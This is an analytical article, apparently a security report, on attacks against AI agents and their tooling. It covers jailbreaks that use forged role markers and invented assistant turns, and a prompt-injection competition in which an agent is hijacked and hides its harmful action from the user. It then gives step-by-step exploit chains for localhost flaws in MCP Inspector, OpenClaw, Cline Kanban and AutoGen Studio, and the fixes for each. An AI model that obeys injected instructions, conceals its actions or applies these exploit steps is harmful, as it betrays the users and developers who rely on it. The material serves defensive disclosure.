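One version of the attack uses the invented answer to make it look as if the model has already agreed, then asks the model to continue. The other gives the model a word-replacement exercise to complete before the harmful answer, because Meng and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful answers later in a reply. They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on three collections of harmful requests. On AdvBench, the largest, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 89% of cases and against GPT-4o in 82%, with up to ten attempts per request.

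The second version succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on a single attempt in 65% or 80% of cases, depending on which of two safety models judged the answers. The first version never succeeded against that model by the stricter count, although it had worked on 57% of requests against the earlier Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues think developers may have trained the newer model to resist it.

The open models ran through Ollama's API, which accepts a list of earlier messages and does not check that the model wrote the ones attributed to the assistant. Anyone who can send requests to an API like this can therefore invent a conversation history without forging role markers. An attacker needs to forge markers when they can supply only a piece of text, such as a web page, so the results are better evidence of what an invented history can do than of how well marker forgery works in practice.

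An attacker also needs to know which markers the model uses, but this is a small obstacle because most people who run local models use a published template. Meng and colleagues also showed that the template can be identified by querying the model. They sent models a text containing the markers of two templates and asked them to repeat it. The parts missing from the replies revealed the right template with about 90% accuracy after at most ten queries.

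### Stripping and escaping the markers

An agent program or inference server can strip untrusted text, which means removing anything that looks like a marker before the text reaches the template. It can also escape the text, which keeps the markers but makes the tokenizer treat them as ordinary characters, so that only the template can produce special tokens. Escaping is usually better because stripping can remove legitimate content, such as part of a page about chat templates that an agent is summarising.

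In simplified form, a server that escapes markers does this:

```
for each message:
    write the role's opening marker as a special token
    cut the content into ordinary tokens only
    write the closing marker as a special token
```

The server has to do this before it joins the messages into one string, because afterward it can't distinguish the markers the template added from those already in the messages.

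Neither defence stops inexact imitations of the markers. Chang and colleagues randomly changed a tenth of the characters in their forged markers, which would get many of them past a filter that looks for exact matches. The attacks still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks against all three models tested. Many of the altered markers could no longer have produced the special token, so the models were probably reacting to text that resembled a marker. The results with closed models also suggest this. Comet's reminder label may not have been a special token either, so developers who invent labels for their own agents need to escape those too.

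Other defences did worse in the same study. Forged markers succeeded more often against warnings in the prompt, delimiters around tool output and repetition of the user's request than plain-text injections did against no defence. Two programs that detect injections reduced the success rate, but they discarded the whole tool output whenever they flagged something, so the agents completed fewer tasks.

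Escaping role markers is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and prevents attackers from forging them exactly. Attackers can still use ordinary prompt injection, but models have become better at resisting it.

### How often injections succeed against newer agents

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest measurement from 2026. It comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The study is not fully independent, because the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and staff of the companies whose models were tested co-wrote the paper.

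Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used tools such as email or online shops, 15 involved coding and 8 had the agent operate a graphical interface. In one, a marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack succeeded if the agent performed the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also kept any sign of it out of the final reply. Code checked the action in 39 scenarios, and a model scored the reply in 34.

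After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack texts worked with few changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

Some conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the paper describes its results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most models also ran with their reasoning mode turned off. But having to hide the attack made success harder, and the results include attempts by beginners and early drafts that nobody expected to work.

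A finished attack can also be more likely to succeed than a single attempt. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 200 equally good and independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker can make those attempts against his own copy of an agent, as Zenity's researchers did with Comet, and send the victim only the text that worked.

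## A web page that could run commands through a developer tool: MCP Inspector

A web page could run commands through MCP Inspector with a single request. No model was involved, and the program that received the request worked as its developers intended. By contrast, an attacker who plants instructions in content has to get a model to follow them, which may take hundreds of attempts.

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers, the programs that give an agent its tools. For example, someone who has written a server that searches a database can run a search by hand in Inspector and check the reply before connecting an agent. Tenable, the security company that found the flaw, counted more than 38,000 downloads a week in 2025. Some developers ran Inspector without choosing to. Lumelsky points out that the quickstart guide for MCP's official Python kit told them to run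 `mcp dev`, which also starts Inspector in the background.

### Why the proxy starts programs

Inspector has two parts. The web client is a page that the developer opens in a browser at port 6274. The proxy is a local server on port 6277 that passes messages between this page and the MCP server under test.

Inspector needs the proxy because of the way most local MCP servers communicate. They use a method called stdio, short for standard input and output, the text channels that every command-line program has. The client starts the MCP server as a new process on the same computer and exchanges messages with it over those channels. A web page can't start a process, so the developer types the command into the web client, which sends it to the proxy. In simplified form, the proxy did this:

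```
when a request to connect arrives:
    read the method, command and arguments from the request
    if the method is stdio:
        start the command with its arguments
        pass messages between the new process and the web client
```

An MCP server can be almost any program, so the proxy has no simple way to detect a command that starts something else. This is acceptable if only the developer's own web client can send commands, but before version 0.14.1 the proxy accepted them from anyone. Tenable's researchers noticed that the web client's requests contained no password or token. They sent the proxy a command that waits for ten seconds, and the proxy ran it.

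OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10 and its cause as missing authentication between the web client and the proxy.

### From an open page to a running command

An attack through the browser had four steps.

1. A developer starts Inspector, and the proxy begins to listen on port 6277.
2. In another tab, the developer opens a page that the attacker controls, such as a blog post about MCP.
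3. A script on the page makes the browser send a GET request to port 6277. The request names stdio as the method and contains the attacker's command.
4. The proxy starts the command with the developer's permissions.

The attacker doesn't need to read the reply, because the command starts when the request arrives. The command can open its own connection to the attacker's server, as it did in Tenable's demonstration. The attacker can then send more commands and read their output over that connection, so closing the browser tab doesn't end the attack. On a developer's computer, the attacker may find source code, cloud credentials and keys to other machines.

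The proxy's CORS settings made things worse by letting any site read its replies. Tenable says the browser sends a preflight request first, which these settings approved. But a plain GET request doesn't normally need a preflight, so stricter CORS settings alone would probably have stopped the page from reading the reply but not from running the command.

Tenable also describes a version of the attack that uses DNS rebinding. Rebinding added little while the proxy let every site read its replies, but it would have mattered more if Anthropic's only fix had been to tighten the CORS settings.

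Neither Tenable nor Lumelsky reports an attack on a real developer, but web pages do contact local ports. Lumelsky mentions that eBay scanned its visitors' ports and Meta and Yandex used connections to localhost to link people's web browsing to apps on their phones.

### What the 0.0.0.0 flaw contributed

Lumelsky's demonstration sent the request to 0.0.0.0. His company, Oligo, had publicised the browsers' handling of this address in 2024 under the name "0.0.0.0 Day".

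Tenable's demonstration sent the request to 127.0.0.1, so the attack didn't need the 0.0.0.0 flaw. The flaw gave the attacker a second address to try on macOS and Linux if the browser blocked 127.0.0.1. Windows doesn't accept 0.0.0.0 as a destination, so an attack there had to use 127.0.0.1. Fixing how browsers handle 0.0.0.0 would therefore have left many users exposed, and it wouldn't have stopped requests from other computers.

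Those requests were also dangerous because the old proxy listened on every network interface. Anyone on the same office or café network could send the proxy a command directly, without waiting for the developer to open a page. Inspector's distinctive replies also make it easy to find in a scan, and Oligo found copies reachable from the internet.

### Eleven weeks from report to fix

Two companies, Tenable and Oligo, found the flaw independently. Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* (2025) includes a timeline of its exchanges with Anthropic. Tenable asked for a security contact on 6 March 2025, but it and Anthropic then disagreed for almost three weeks about whose disclosure policy would apply. Tenable sent the details on 26 March. When Oligo reported the same flaw on 18 April, Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it and that it was working on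 a fix.

On 6 June, Tenable alerted Anthropic to public material about the flaw. Anthropic confirmed the fix on 13 June, 79 days after receiving the details. Lumelsky thanks Anthropic for acting promptly. That is generous given how serious and easy to exploit the flaw was, although 79 days is within the 90 that security researchers commonly allow.

Lumelsky's article of 27 June attracted a lot of attention, and Tenable later complained that some coverage left out its part in the discovery. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable.

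### What each check in version 0.14.1 prevents

Version 0.14.1 still starts whatever command the developer enters. Anthropic left that function alone and restricted who can use it.

The main protection is a session token, a long random value that the proxy creates when it starts. Inspector prints a link containing the token, and the web client opened through that link includes the token in its requests. A hostile page can still send a request to port 6277, but it cannot obtain the token, and the proxy rejects requests without it. Lumelsky compares this to Jupyter, a popular program for running code in a browser, which protects its local server in the same way.

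The proxy also listens only on localhost now, and it accepts web requests only from local origins with the web client's port number.

| Source of the request | Session token | Listening only on localhost | Origin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page, sent directly to the local port | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the request has an Origin header |
| A web page, after DNS rebinding | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the request has an Origin header |
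| Another computer on the network | Stops it | Stops it | No effect, because the sender can forge the header |

Lumelsky's claim that the Origin check completely removes the attack from public websites is too strong for the check alone. Browsers omit the Origin header from some GET requests, such as those sent when a page loads an address as an image, and the old proxy started commands in response to GET requests. The check stops these requests only if the server also rejects requests with no Origin header. The token blocks them either way.

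Developers can get around a login problem by turning off the token with the `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` setting, but this would bring back much of the original risk.

Updating one copy of Inspector doesn't update the others. Many developers have one copy installed for the whole computer and others inside individual projects, and other software includes it too. `npm list -g` shows only the version installed for the whole computer, so each project that includes Inspector needs its own check.

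### The same missing check in MCPJam Inspector

Seven months after Anthropic's fix, a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-23744, became public in MCPJam Inspector, a separate open-source program for developing and testing MCP servers. MCPJam Inspector accepted requests to connect to MCP servers without authentication and ran the command and arguments in each request. It also listened on every network interface (0.0.0.0). OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) lists versions up to 1.4.2 as affected and 1.4.3 as fixed.

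An attacker who could reach the port needed to send only one request, and the victim didn't have to visit a page or click anything. A home router normally blocks connections from the internet, so the most likely attackers were on the same network, unless the developer ran the program on a public server.

Both this program and Anthropic's tool were open to anyone who could reach the port. The advisory calls this flaw more severe on the grounds that the earlier attack needed the victim to click a malicious link. But Anthropic's proxy also listened on every interface, and Tenable took over a test machine by sending it a request across the network. The scores of 9.8 and 9.4 don't show which flaw is more severe, because they come from different versions of the scoring system.

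For MCPJam, attacking through a web page was probably the harder route. The published demonstration sends its command as JSON in a POST request, so a page could have exploited the flaw only if the server approved the browser's preflight request or accepted the same data labelled as plain text.

### When the MCP server is hostile

In September 2025, another flaw let attackers run commands through the official Inspector, this time without having to bypass the token. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

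Some remote MCP servers require a login and send the client an address where it should redirect the user. Inspector didn't check that address properly. A hostile server could return an address containing a script, and the script would run inside Inspector's web page. From there it could make the proxy run a command.

None of the checks added in June would prevent this. The request comes from the developer's own computer and has the right origin, and a script inside the web client can use the token the client already has. The developer must first connect to the attacker's server, but trying out unfamiliar servers is a normal use of a testing tool. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw by validating the address.

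A similar flaw in OpenCode, a popular coding agent, shows that validating the address isn't always enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a report that Pillar Security published on 19 October 2026. During login, a hostile MCP server sent OpenCode an address. On Windows, a component passed the address to PowerShell, the system's command shell, without quoting it correctly, so PowerShell treated part of it as a command. A rule that allowed only web addresses would not have stopped the attack, because the address could be valid HTTPS. According to Pillar, an update to the component fixed the problem by adding the missing quoting.

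OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, released the fix in version 1.18.33 on 28 September without a public advisory. Automated update warnings rely on such advisories, so they won't alert people with older versions. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, an odd exclusion for a program that lets users connect to servers run by strangers.

A working group is rebuilding Inspector with shared code for the web page and the command-line versions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Inspector V2*. The 2026 version described in Model Context Protocol's documentation still uses a token, creating a new one at each launch and including it in the link it opens.

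### Whether starting any command is itself a flaw

*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, blames MCP's design. It argues that Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP programs, contain a critical vulnerability because they run any command they are given for starting a local server. It claims that this exposes up to 200,000 servers.

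The researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users add their own MCP server by supplying a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command a user entered ran on the machine hosting the program. If no MCP server started, the command still ran before the error message appeared. The researchers say they used the same weakness to run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers.

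Anthropic called this expected behaviour and declined to treat it as a vulnerability, because the user must explicitly permit the change to the configuration file. It later revised its security guidance to advise caution with stdio and make developers responsible for using it safely.

The owner of a computer can already run any command on it, so letting them name one in a settings file gives them no new power. Anthropic's argument therefore holds for a program on someone's own computer, but not for a website that runs a visitor's command on the company's server without the company's approval. The website is mainly at fault in that case, but OX reasonably complains that many developers won't know that a field labelled "server" can start any program.

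It is hard to see how the kits could tell safe commands from harmful ones, since a list of permitted programs would have to include tools such as `npx`, which developers use to launch MCP servers and which can download and run any package. The design can probably be made reasonably safe, since Anthropic fixed CVE-2025-49596 in Inspector without removing stdio or limiting the commands. OX's figure of 200,000 is best read as an estimate of how many servers use the design, and it doesn't show that an outsider can supply the command to each of them.

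### What MCP requires of local servers

A server that uses only stdio opens no port, so a web page can't connect to it. The specification has three security rules for MCP servers that communicate over HTTP. All three were in the version dated 26 March 2025, the same day Tenable sent Anthropic its report. In the specification, "must" marks a strict requirement, and "should" allows exceptions for good reasons.

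| Rule for MCP servers that use HTTP | Strength | Inspector's proxy before 0.14.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the Origin header on every incoming connection | Must | Accepted every origin |
| When running locally, listen only on 127.0.0.1 | Should | Listened on every interface |
| Authenticate every connection | Should | Had no authentication |

Inspector's proxy is a testing tool that sits between a web page and an MCP server, so the rules may not strictly have applied to it. It followed none of the three, and following either of the two "should" rules would have blocked at least the attacks from other computers. The November 2025 version of the rules adds that a server must reject any request that has an invalid Origin header with error code 403 ("forbidden").

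For most of 2025, the official kits left much of this to the developer. Both the Python and the TypeScript kit included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default. In December 2025 the maintainers published these default settings as two vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-66416 and CVE-2025-66414, and changed them in version 1.23.0 of the Python kit and 1.24.0 of the TypeScript kit. A server built with the kits' standard set-up functions now checks the Host header automatically if it listens on localhost.

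The new default doesn't cover servers built from the kits' lower-level parts or servers that listen on 0.0.0.0, so their developers have to turn on rebinding protection themselves. Neither kit requires authentication by default, so a local MCP server can reject rebinding attacks from web pages and still accept requests from any other program that connects to it.

MCP also doesn't specify how a server should protect the database or cloud service behind it. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and found vulnerabilities in three widely used ones, for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's database service. Missing authentication was among the causes, and the Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The review concentrated on the connection between each server and the system behind it, so the low rate of three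 in 300 is weak evidence of how many servers would accept a request from a web page.

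## Web pages that took control through WebSockets: OpenClaw and Cline

Developers run MCP Inspector while testing, but an agent's control server usually runs for as long as the agent does. A web page that gets into that server can use everything the owner has connected to the agent. Between late January and May 2026, researchers published three such attacks, two on OpenClaw and one on a task board for the coding assistant Cline. All three used WebSocket connections, which any page can open to a local server unless the server or browser blocks them.

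### What an authenticated client of OpenClaw's gateway can do

OpenClaw's gateway is a WebSocket server that listens on 127.0.0.1, port 18789, by default. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes how the gateway stores the agent's settings, manages its conversations and passes messages between the model and outside services. The gateway also connects to nodes, companion programs on the user's computers and phones that let the agent use those devices, for instance to run commands, take screenshots or read contacts.

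A client that connects to the gateway declares what type of program it is, such as the web dashboard or the command-line tool. It then logs in with a long random token or a password the user chose. A client with administrator permissions can do almost anything the owner can.

| Area | What the client can do |
|---|---|
| Conversations | Give the agent instructions and read past sessions |
| Settings | Change the AI provider, the security settings and the files that hold the agent's memory |
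| Devices | List the nodes, send them commands and approve new devices |
| Messages | Write to people through connected services such as Telegram or Slack |
| Scheduled tasks | Add jobs that the agent will run later |

Scheduled jobs, in the last row, matter because they can keep running after the user closes the malicious page. The gateway hides stored passwords and keys when it sends its configuration to a client, so an attacker who reads the settings learns which services the owner uses but not how to log in to them. The attacker could still tell the agent to look for keys elsewhere, and Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) gives the example of searching a developer's Slack history.

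### CVE-2026-25253: a link that gave away the token

The first attack started with OpenClaw's dashboard, the web page from which a user controls the agent. The dashboard saved the gateway token in the browser so that the user didn't have to enter it each time. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces the flaw through three parts of the dashboard's code:

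1. The dashboard's web address could include a setting that named the gateway to use. The dashboard accepted any value and saved it.
2. The dashboard connected to that gateway as soon as the page loaded.
3. It included the saved token in its connection request.

None of these steps is dangerous by itself, and they might be convenient for someone with gateways on several machines. But an attacker could write a link that opened the victim's own dashboard and named the attacker's server as the gateway. When the victim opened it, the dashboard sent the token to the attacker.

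The attacker could then log in to any gateway that was reachable from the internet. Most people run OpenClaw on localhost, though, where an outsider can't use the token from his own computer. The researcher at depthfirst, a security company, solved this by attacking from the victim's browser:

1. The victim visits the attacker's page. A script opens the altered dashboard link in another window, and the attacker's server receives the token.
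2. The script opens a WebSocket to port 18789 on the victim's machine and logs in with the token. The gateway doesn't check the Origin header, so it accepts the connection.
3. The script changes two settings. The agent will no longer ask before running dangerous commands, and it will run them directly on the computer instead of in a container.
4. The script uses the gateway's own function for running commands to run one of the attacker's choice.

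The gateway ran the command directly, without involving the language model. The approval prompts didn't help, because the stolen token included permission to turn them off. OpenClaw's developers had designed the prompts to restrain a misbehaving agent, and the prompts offer little protection against someone who can log in as the owner.

The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), confirms that the attack works even if the gateway listens only on localhost. The attack affected anyone who had logged in to the dashboard. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits the discovery to André Baptista and Mav Levin.

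The Hacker News (2026) dates the fix, version 2026.1.29, to 30 January and gives the severity as 8.8 out of 10. According to depthfirst, only versions up to 2026.1.24-1 were vulnerable, but the advisory includes everything up to 2026.1.28, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 2026.1.29. Treating all versions before the fix as vulnerable is safer. depthfirst praises the team's speed but doesn't give the date of its report, so the response time is unknown.

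In the fixed version, the dashboard asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This prevents the silent leak, but anyone whose token had already leaked also needed to replace it, because updating doesn't change the token. The fix didn't add the Origin check that the gateway lacked. According to SonicWall, OpenClaw's developers added origin checks in later updates.

It is unclear whether anyone used this flaw against real victims. On 3 February, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted a working demonstration but no attacks, in an assessment attached to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* labels the flaw "exploited" without identifying a victim or an attacker. It lists 11 published exploits, but some are only a scanner or a written description. Working code was public within days, so people who updated late may have been attacked even though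 no cases are confirmed.

### ClawJacked: a web page that guessed the password

On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security published a second attack, which it named ClawJacked. It targeted users who protected their gateway with a password, and it didn't involve the dashboard's link or a stolen token.

1. The victim opens a malicious page, and its script opens a WebSocket to the gateway on localhost.
2. The script declares itself to be OpenClaw's command-line tool and tries a password. If the password is wrong, it tries another.
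3. Once a password works, the script registers as a trusted device. The gateway approves it without showing the user a prompt.
4. The script now has administrator permissions and can give the agent orders.

Luz, who leads research at Oasis, found three weaknesses behind this. In simplified form, the gateway did the following:

```
when a client connects:
    if it claims to be the dashboard or the chat page:
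        check the Origin header
    if the connection comes from this computer:
        do not count wrong passwords
        approve a new device without asking the user
```

The first condition depended on how the client identified itself. OpenClaw's developers had reasoned that command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser, so they have no web origin to check. But a script in a web page could identify itself as one of these clients. The browser still sent the malicious page's address in the Origin header, but the gateway didn't check it.

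The second condition depended on the connection's network address. The browser was running on the victim's computer, so its connection came from 127.0.0.1, just like one from a legitimate local tool. The gateway could have distinguished the two because only the browser's request contained an Origin header naming an external website, but it didn't use that header when deciding whether a client was local.

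The exemptions probably seemed harmless. Without them, a misconfigured tool that kept retrying an old password could lock its owner out, and users would have to approve every program they installed on their own machine. ClawJacked worked on gateways that listened only on localhost, whereas the poisoning of OpenClaw's logs mainly threatened gateways exposed to the internet.

Browsers offered little protection at the time. Luz reports that in early 2026 Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations would open such a connection without asking the user. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSockets from HTTPS pages, even to localhost. That rule doesn't apply to plain HTTP pages, so an attacker could probably have avoided it. Chrome's permission prompt did not cover WebSockets until later.

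### How long the guessing takes

Oasis's script made more than 300 guesses a second, each over a new connection with a full login attempt. If *N* is the number of possible passwords and *r* the number of guesses per second, trying them all takes *N*/*r* seconds. For a list of 100,000 common passwords at 300 guesses a second, this is

100,000 / 300 ≈ 333 seconds,

or about five and a half minutes. If the right password is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, the script will find it in half that time on average.

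Luz doesn't give the length of the random token, so the table uses an assumed length of 128 random bits, which is 32 characters in hexadecimal. It also includes a token half as long, in case the real one is shorter.

| What the script has to guess | Possibilities | Time to try them all at 300 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password from a list of common ones | 100,000 | 5 minutes 33 seconds |
| Eight random lowercase letters | 209 billion | 22 years |
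| A random 64-bit token | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 billion years |
| A random 128-bit token | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ years |

The gateway normally allowed ten password attempts a minute and imposed a five-minute lockout on anyone who exceeded that. At ten guesses a minute, trying the whole list of 100,000 common passwords would take almost seven days, and the victim would have to keep the page open throughout. But the gateway exempted local connections from this limit, so the script could guess 1,800 times as fast.

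Luz writes that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance" at this speed. This is true of passwords on such a list, which probably includes many that people choose for a service only they are supposed to reach, but a long or unusual password would have withstood the attack. The project's own advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), states that the attack works only if the gateway uses a password and the attacker can guess it in a feasible number of attempts. Oasis's claim that any website could take over a developer's agent needs that qualification, and Oasis doesn't estimate how many users had chosen a password over a token.

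The severity ratings vary for a similar reason. Oasis reports that OpenClaw's team classified the flaw as high severity, but the advisory labels it "moderate" and gives it a score of 7.5 under one version of the scoring system and 5.7 under the next. The 7.5 is based on a network attack and the 5.7 on a local one. A web page that attacks through the victim's own browser doesn't exactly match either category.

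### What OpenClaw changed in response

OpenClaw's developers released a fix less than 24 hours after Oasis reported the flaw, whereas Anthropic had taken 79 days to fix MCP Inspector. OpenClaw's code change, *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain*, makes the gateway treat any request with an Origin header as coming from a browser, regardless of how the client identifies itself. Local programs that aren't browsers keep their exemptions.

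| | Web page in a browser | Another program on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin header | The gateway checks it for every type of client | No check, unless the program claims to be the dashboard or chat page |
| Wrong passwords | Always count towards the limit | Don't count, unless the owner changes a setting |
| New device | The user must approve it, unless it is the dashboard or chat page | The gateway approves it without a prompt |

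A malicious page can still identify itself as the dashboard to try to use the exception for the dashboard and chat page, but the gateway will then reject its origin. The exemptions for other local programs carry more risk, because malware on the computer could still guess passwords at full speed. However, such malware usually has the user's permissions already and can do a lot of damage without OpenClaw.

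The change also closed the local route that depthfirst had used in January. One of the new tests sends the correct token from a foreign origin and passes only if the gateway refuses the connection. A web page that steals a token can therefore no longer use it through the victim's browser. If the gateway is reachable from the internet, however, an attacker with a stolen token can still connect from their own program and leave out the Origin header.

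Some gaps took longer to close. SonicWall describes an earlier origin check that accepted a connection if its Origin matched its Host header, a comparison that DNS rebinding defeats. The documentation that came with the ClawJacked fix mentions this comparison only as an optional "dangerous mode". The new check also skipped proxied requests. OpenClaw Watch (2026), an unofficial project tracker, reports that version 2026.3.11 closed a way for web pages to hijack WebSockets in installations that trust a proxy.

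OpenClaw still gives a great deal of power to anyone who logs in. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (July 2026) restates that authenticated users of the gateway are trusted by design. It describes a flaw in which one of OpenClaw's functions could send the gateway's credentials to a local address supplied by the model, much as the dashboard had sent them to an address in a link. A program that attaches credentials to a request needs to check the destination first, regardless of who chose it.

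### The fixed version and the claim of real attacks

Sources disagree about which release fixed ClawJacked. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) and Techzine both name 2026.2.26, but the primary sources point to 2026.2.25. A note in the code change says it would ship in that release, the project's advisory lists 2026.2.24 as the last affected version, and Oasis tells users to install 2026.2.25 or later. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, also points to 2026.2.25.

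The confusion probably comes from OpenClaw's version numbers, which look like dates. The Hacker News reports that 2026.2.25 came out on 26 February, so a writer could easily have mistaken the release date for the version number. Anyone who followed the news reports and installed 2026.2.26 also got the fix.

It is less clear whether attackers used ClawJacked. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* includes a summary, marked as AI-generated, which says that attackers had exploited the flaw "in the wild" and that malware campaigns had used it, but names no campaign or victim. Oasis describes only its own demonstration, and the CISA assessment in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* records no exploitation.

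The OECD summary may have merged two stories. The Hacker News article on ClawJacked also covers unrelated campaigns that spread a password stealer through malicious skills on ClawHub. A language model summarising this kind of coverage could have connected the password stealer with the gateway's password, though this is a guess. Without any evidence of an attack, the summary shouldn't count as confirmation of one. Nobody can rule out an attack either, because the old gateway didn't log failed password attempts from the same computer, so a victim would have had little to find.

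### Cline Kanban: a terminal open to any page

Two months after the OpenClaw fix, Oasis disclosed a similar flaw in Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's kanban feature adds a web-based task board where developers can assign work to agents and watch their progress. A local server on port 3484 connects the board to the agents.

*Hijacking the Agent* (Layani, 2026) reports that version 0.1.59 of this server accepted WebSocket connections from anyone. None of its three WebSocket endpoints checked the Origin header or required a password, token or session.

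| Endpoint | What the board used it for | What a malicious page could do |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace state | Keeping the board up to date | Read file paths, task descriptions, Git branch names and conversations with the agent |
| Terminal input and output | Showing an agent's terminal and passing on what the developer typed | Type into the terminal |
| Terminal control | Managing an agent's session | Stop a running task |

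The first endpoint sent a full copy of the workspace's state as soon as a page connected, followed by updates as the developer worked. This data alone could reveal unreleased features or any credentials the developer had pasted into a conversation. The attacker could also see which tasks were running and get the identifiers needed to connect to the tasks' terminals.

To run a command, the page waited until an agent was working. It then connected to that agent's terminal and sent a request to run the command, followed by the Enter character. The agent received this as a message from its user.

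Cline's "bypass permissions" setting, which was on by default, lets the agent run shell commands and change files without asking for approval each time. The web page could therefore enter text that made the agent run the attacker's command with the developer's full permissions and without their approval. The developer might have accepted this setting on the assumption that only they could give the agent work.

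Layani sensibly recommends turning the setting off, but that alone might not have stopped this attack. If Cline's approval prompt appears in the same terminal, a page that can enter a request there could also approve it. Approval prompts are more useful where the requester can't reach them.

Unlike the January attack on OpenClaw, this attack involved the model, because the page typed into an agent rather than an ordinary command line. A cautious model might refuse to download and run a script from an unknown site. But the model could not detect that the request came from a stranger, and developers regularly ask coding agents to run installation scripts. *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (OSV, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent ran the command and a dialog box appeared on the victim's Mac.

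*Cross the Cline* (Layani, 2026) says the developer would notice nothing unusual. But Layani's technical paper mentions that the injected text appears in the terminal alongside the developer's own, so someone watching the terminal could have seen a request they hadn't typed. Later, an investigator looking at the server couldn't have told the injected text from the developer's, because the server didn't record the origin of its connections.

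The advisory lists successful tests in Chrome, Firefox and Arc but doesn't give the versions. The versions matter because Chrome had extended its permission prompt to WebSockets in April, a month before Oasis published the flaw. An up-to-date Chrome should have asked the developer before connecting, so Layani's statement that browsers provide no automatic protection was out of date for some users. It remained true for anyone with an older browser, and a developer could still have clicked "allow".

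### Comparing the three flaws

| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked | Cline Kanban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needed besides a visit to his page | A gateway token saved in the victim's browser | A password that he could guess | A running server, and an active task if he wanted to run commands |
| What the server failed to check | The origin of the connection | The origin of most types of client | The origin, and any login |
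| Severity | 8.8 | 7.5 | 9.7 by Oasis, 9.6 in the advisory |
| Fixed in | OpenClaw 2026.1.29 | OpenClaw 2026.2.25 | Kanban 0.1.66 |
| Time from report to fix | Not published | Under 24 hours | Not published |

Cline's flaw was the easiest to exploit because an attacker didn't need to steal or guess a credential. OpenClaw required a login, and users with a random token were safe from ClawJacked. Cline's higher severity score therefore seems fair, even though an OpenClaw gateway often gives access to more of its owner's accounts and data.

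In TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap*, Layani said that the Cline attack was "built from old parts" and that the program receiving the messages was now more powerful. The advisory recommends familiar protections, an Origin check on every WebSocket request and a random session token, similar to those Anthropic added to MCP Inspector.

Oasis reported the flaw to Cline before publishing it on 7 May. Layani says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Cline's team responded very quickly, but the article doesn't give the dates.

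The server is in a package called `kanban`, which Oasis says is safe from version 0.1.66, but the advisory lists the main `cline` package as affected, in all versions up to 2.13.0. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) still stated that no solution was available. A scanner that uses this data could warn a developer who already has the fixed server, or miss an old copy of `kanban` that someone installed separately. Developers can instead check the version of `kanban` itself.

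## When the agent's own browser reaches localhost: AutoGen Studio

In the attacks on OpenClaw and Cline, the user had to open the attacker's page. An agent with its own browser can open the page instead. Microsoft (2026) described such an attack on 18 June and named it AutoJack, because the attacker in effect carjacks the agent's browser. The target was AutoGen Studio, a web interface for building and trying out agents. It is part of AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research for multi-agent systems.

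Developers use AutoGen Studio to build agents, attach tools and run quick experiments. It runs as a local server, by default on port 8081. The tools can include MCP servers, so AutoGen Studio needs to start programs on the developer's computer, as MCP Inspector's proxy does. Microsoft calls AutoGen Studio a research prototype whose default settings favour easy experimentation over security.

### From a request for a summary to a running command

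To test the attack, Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that summarizes web pages. It used an AutoGen component called MultimodalWebSurfer, which operates a headless browser (one without a visible window). The attack went like this:

1. The developer runs AutoGen Studio and the summarizing agent on the same computer.
2. The user gives the agent the address of the attacker's page and asks for a summary.
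3. The headless browser loads the page and runs its script.
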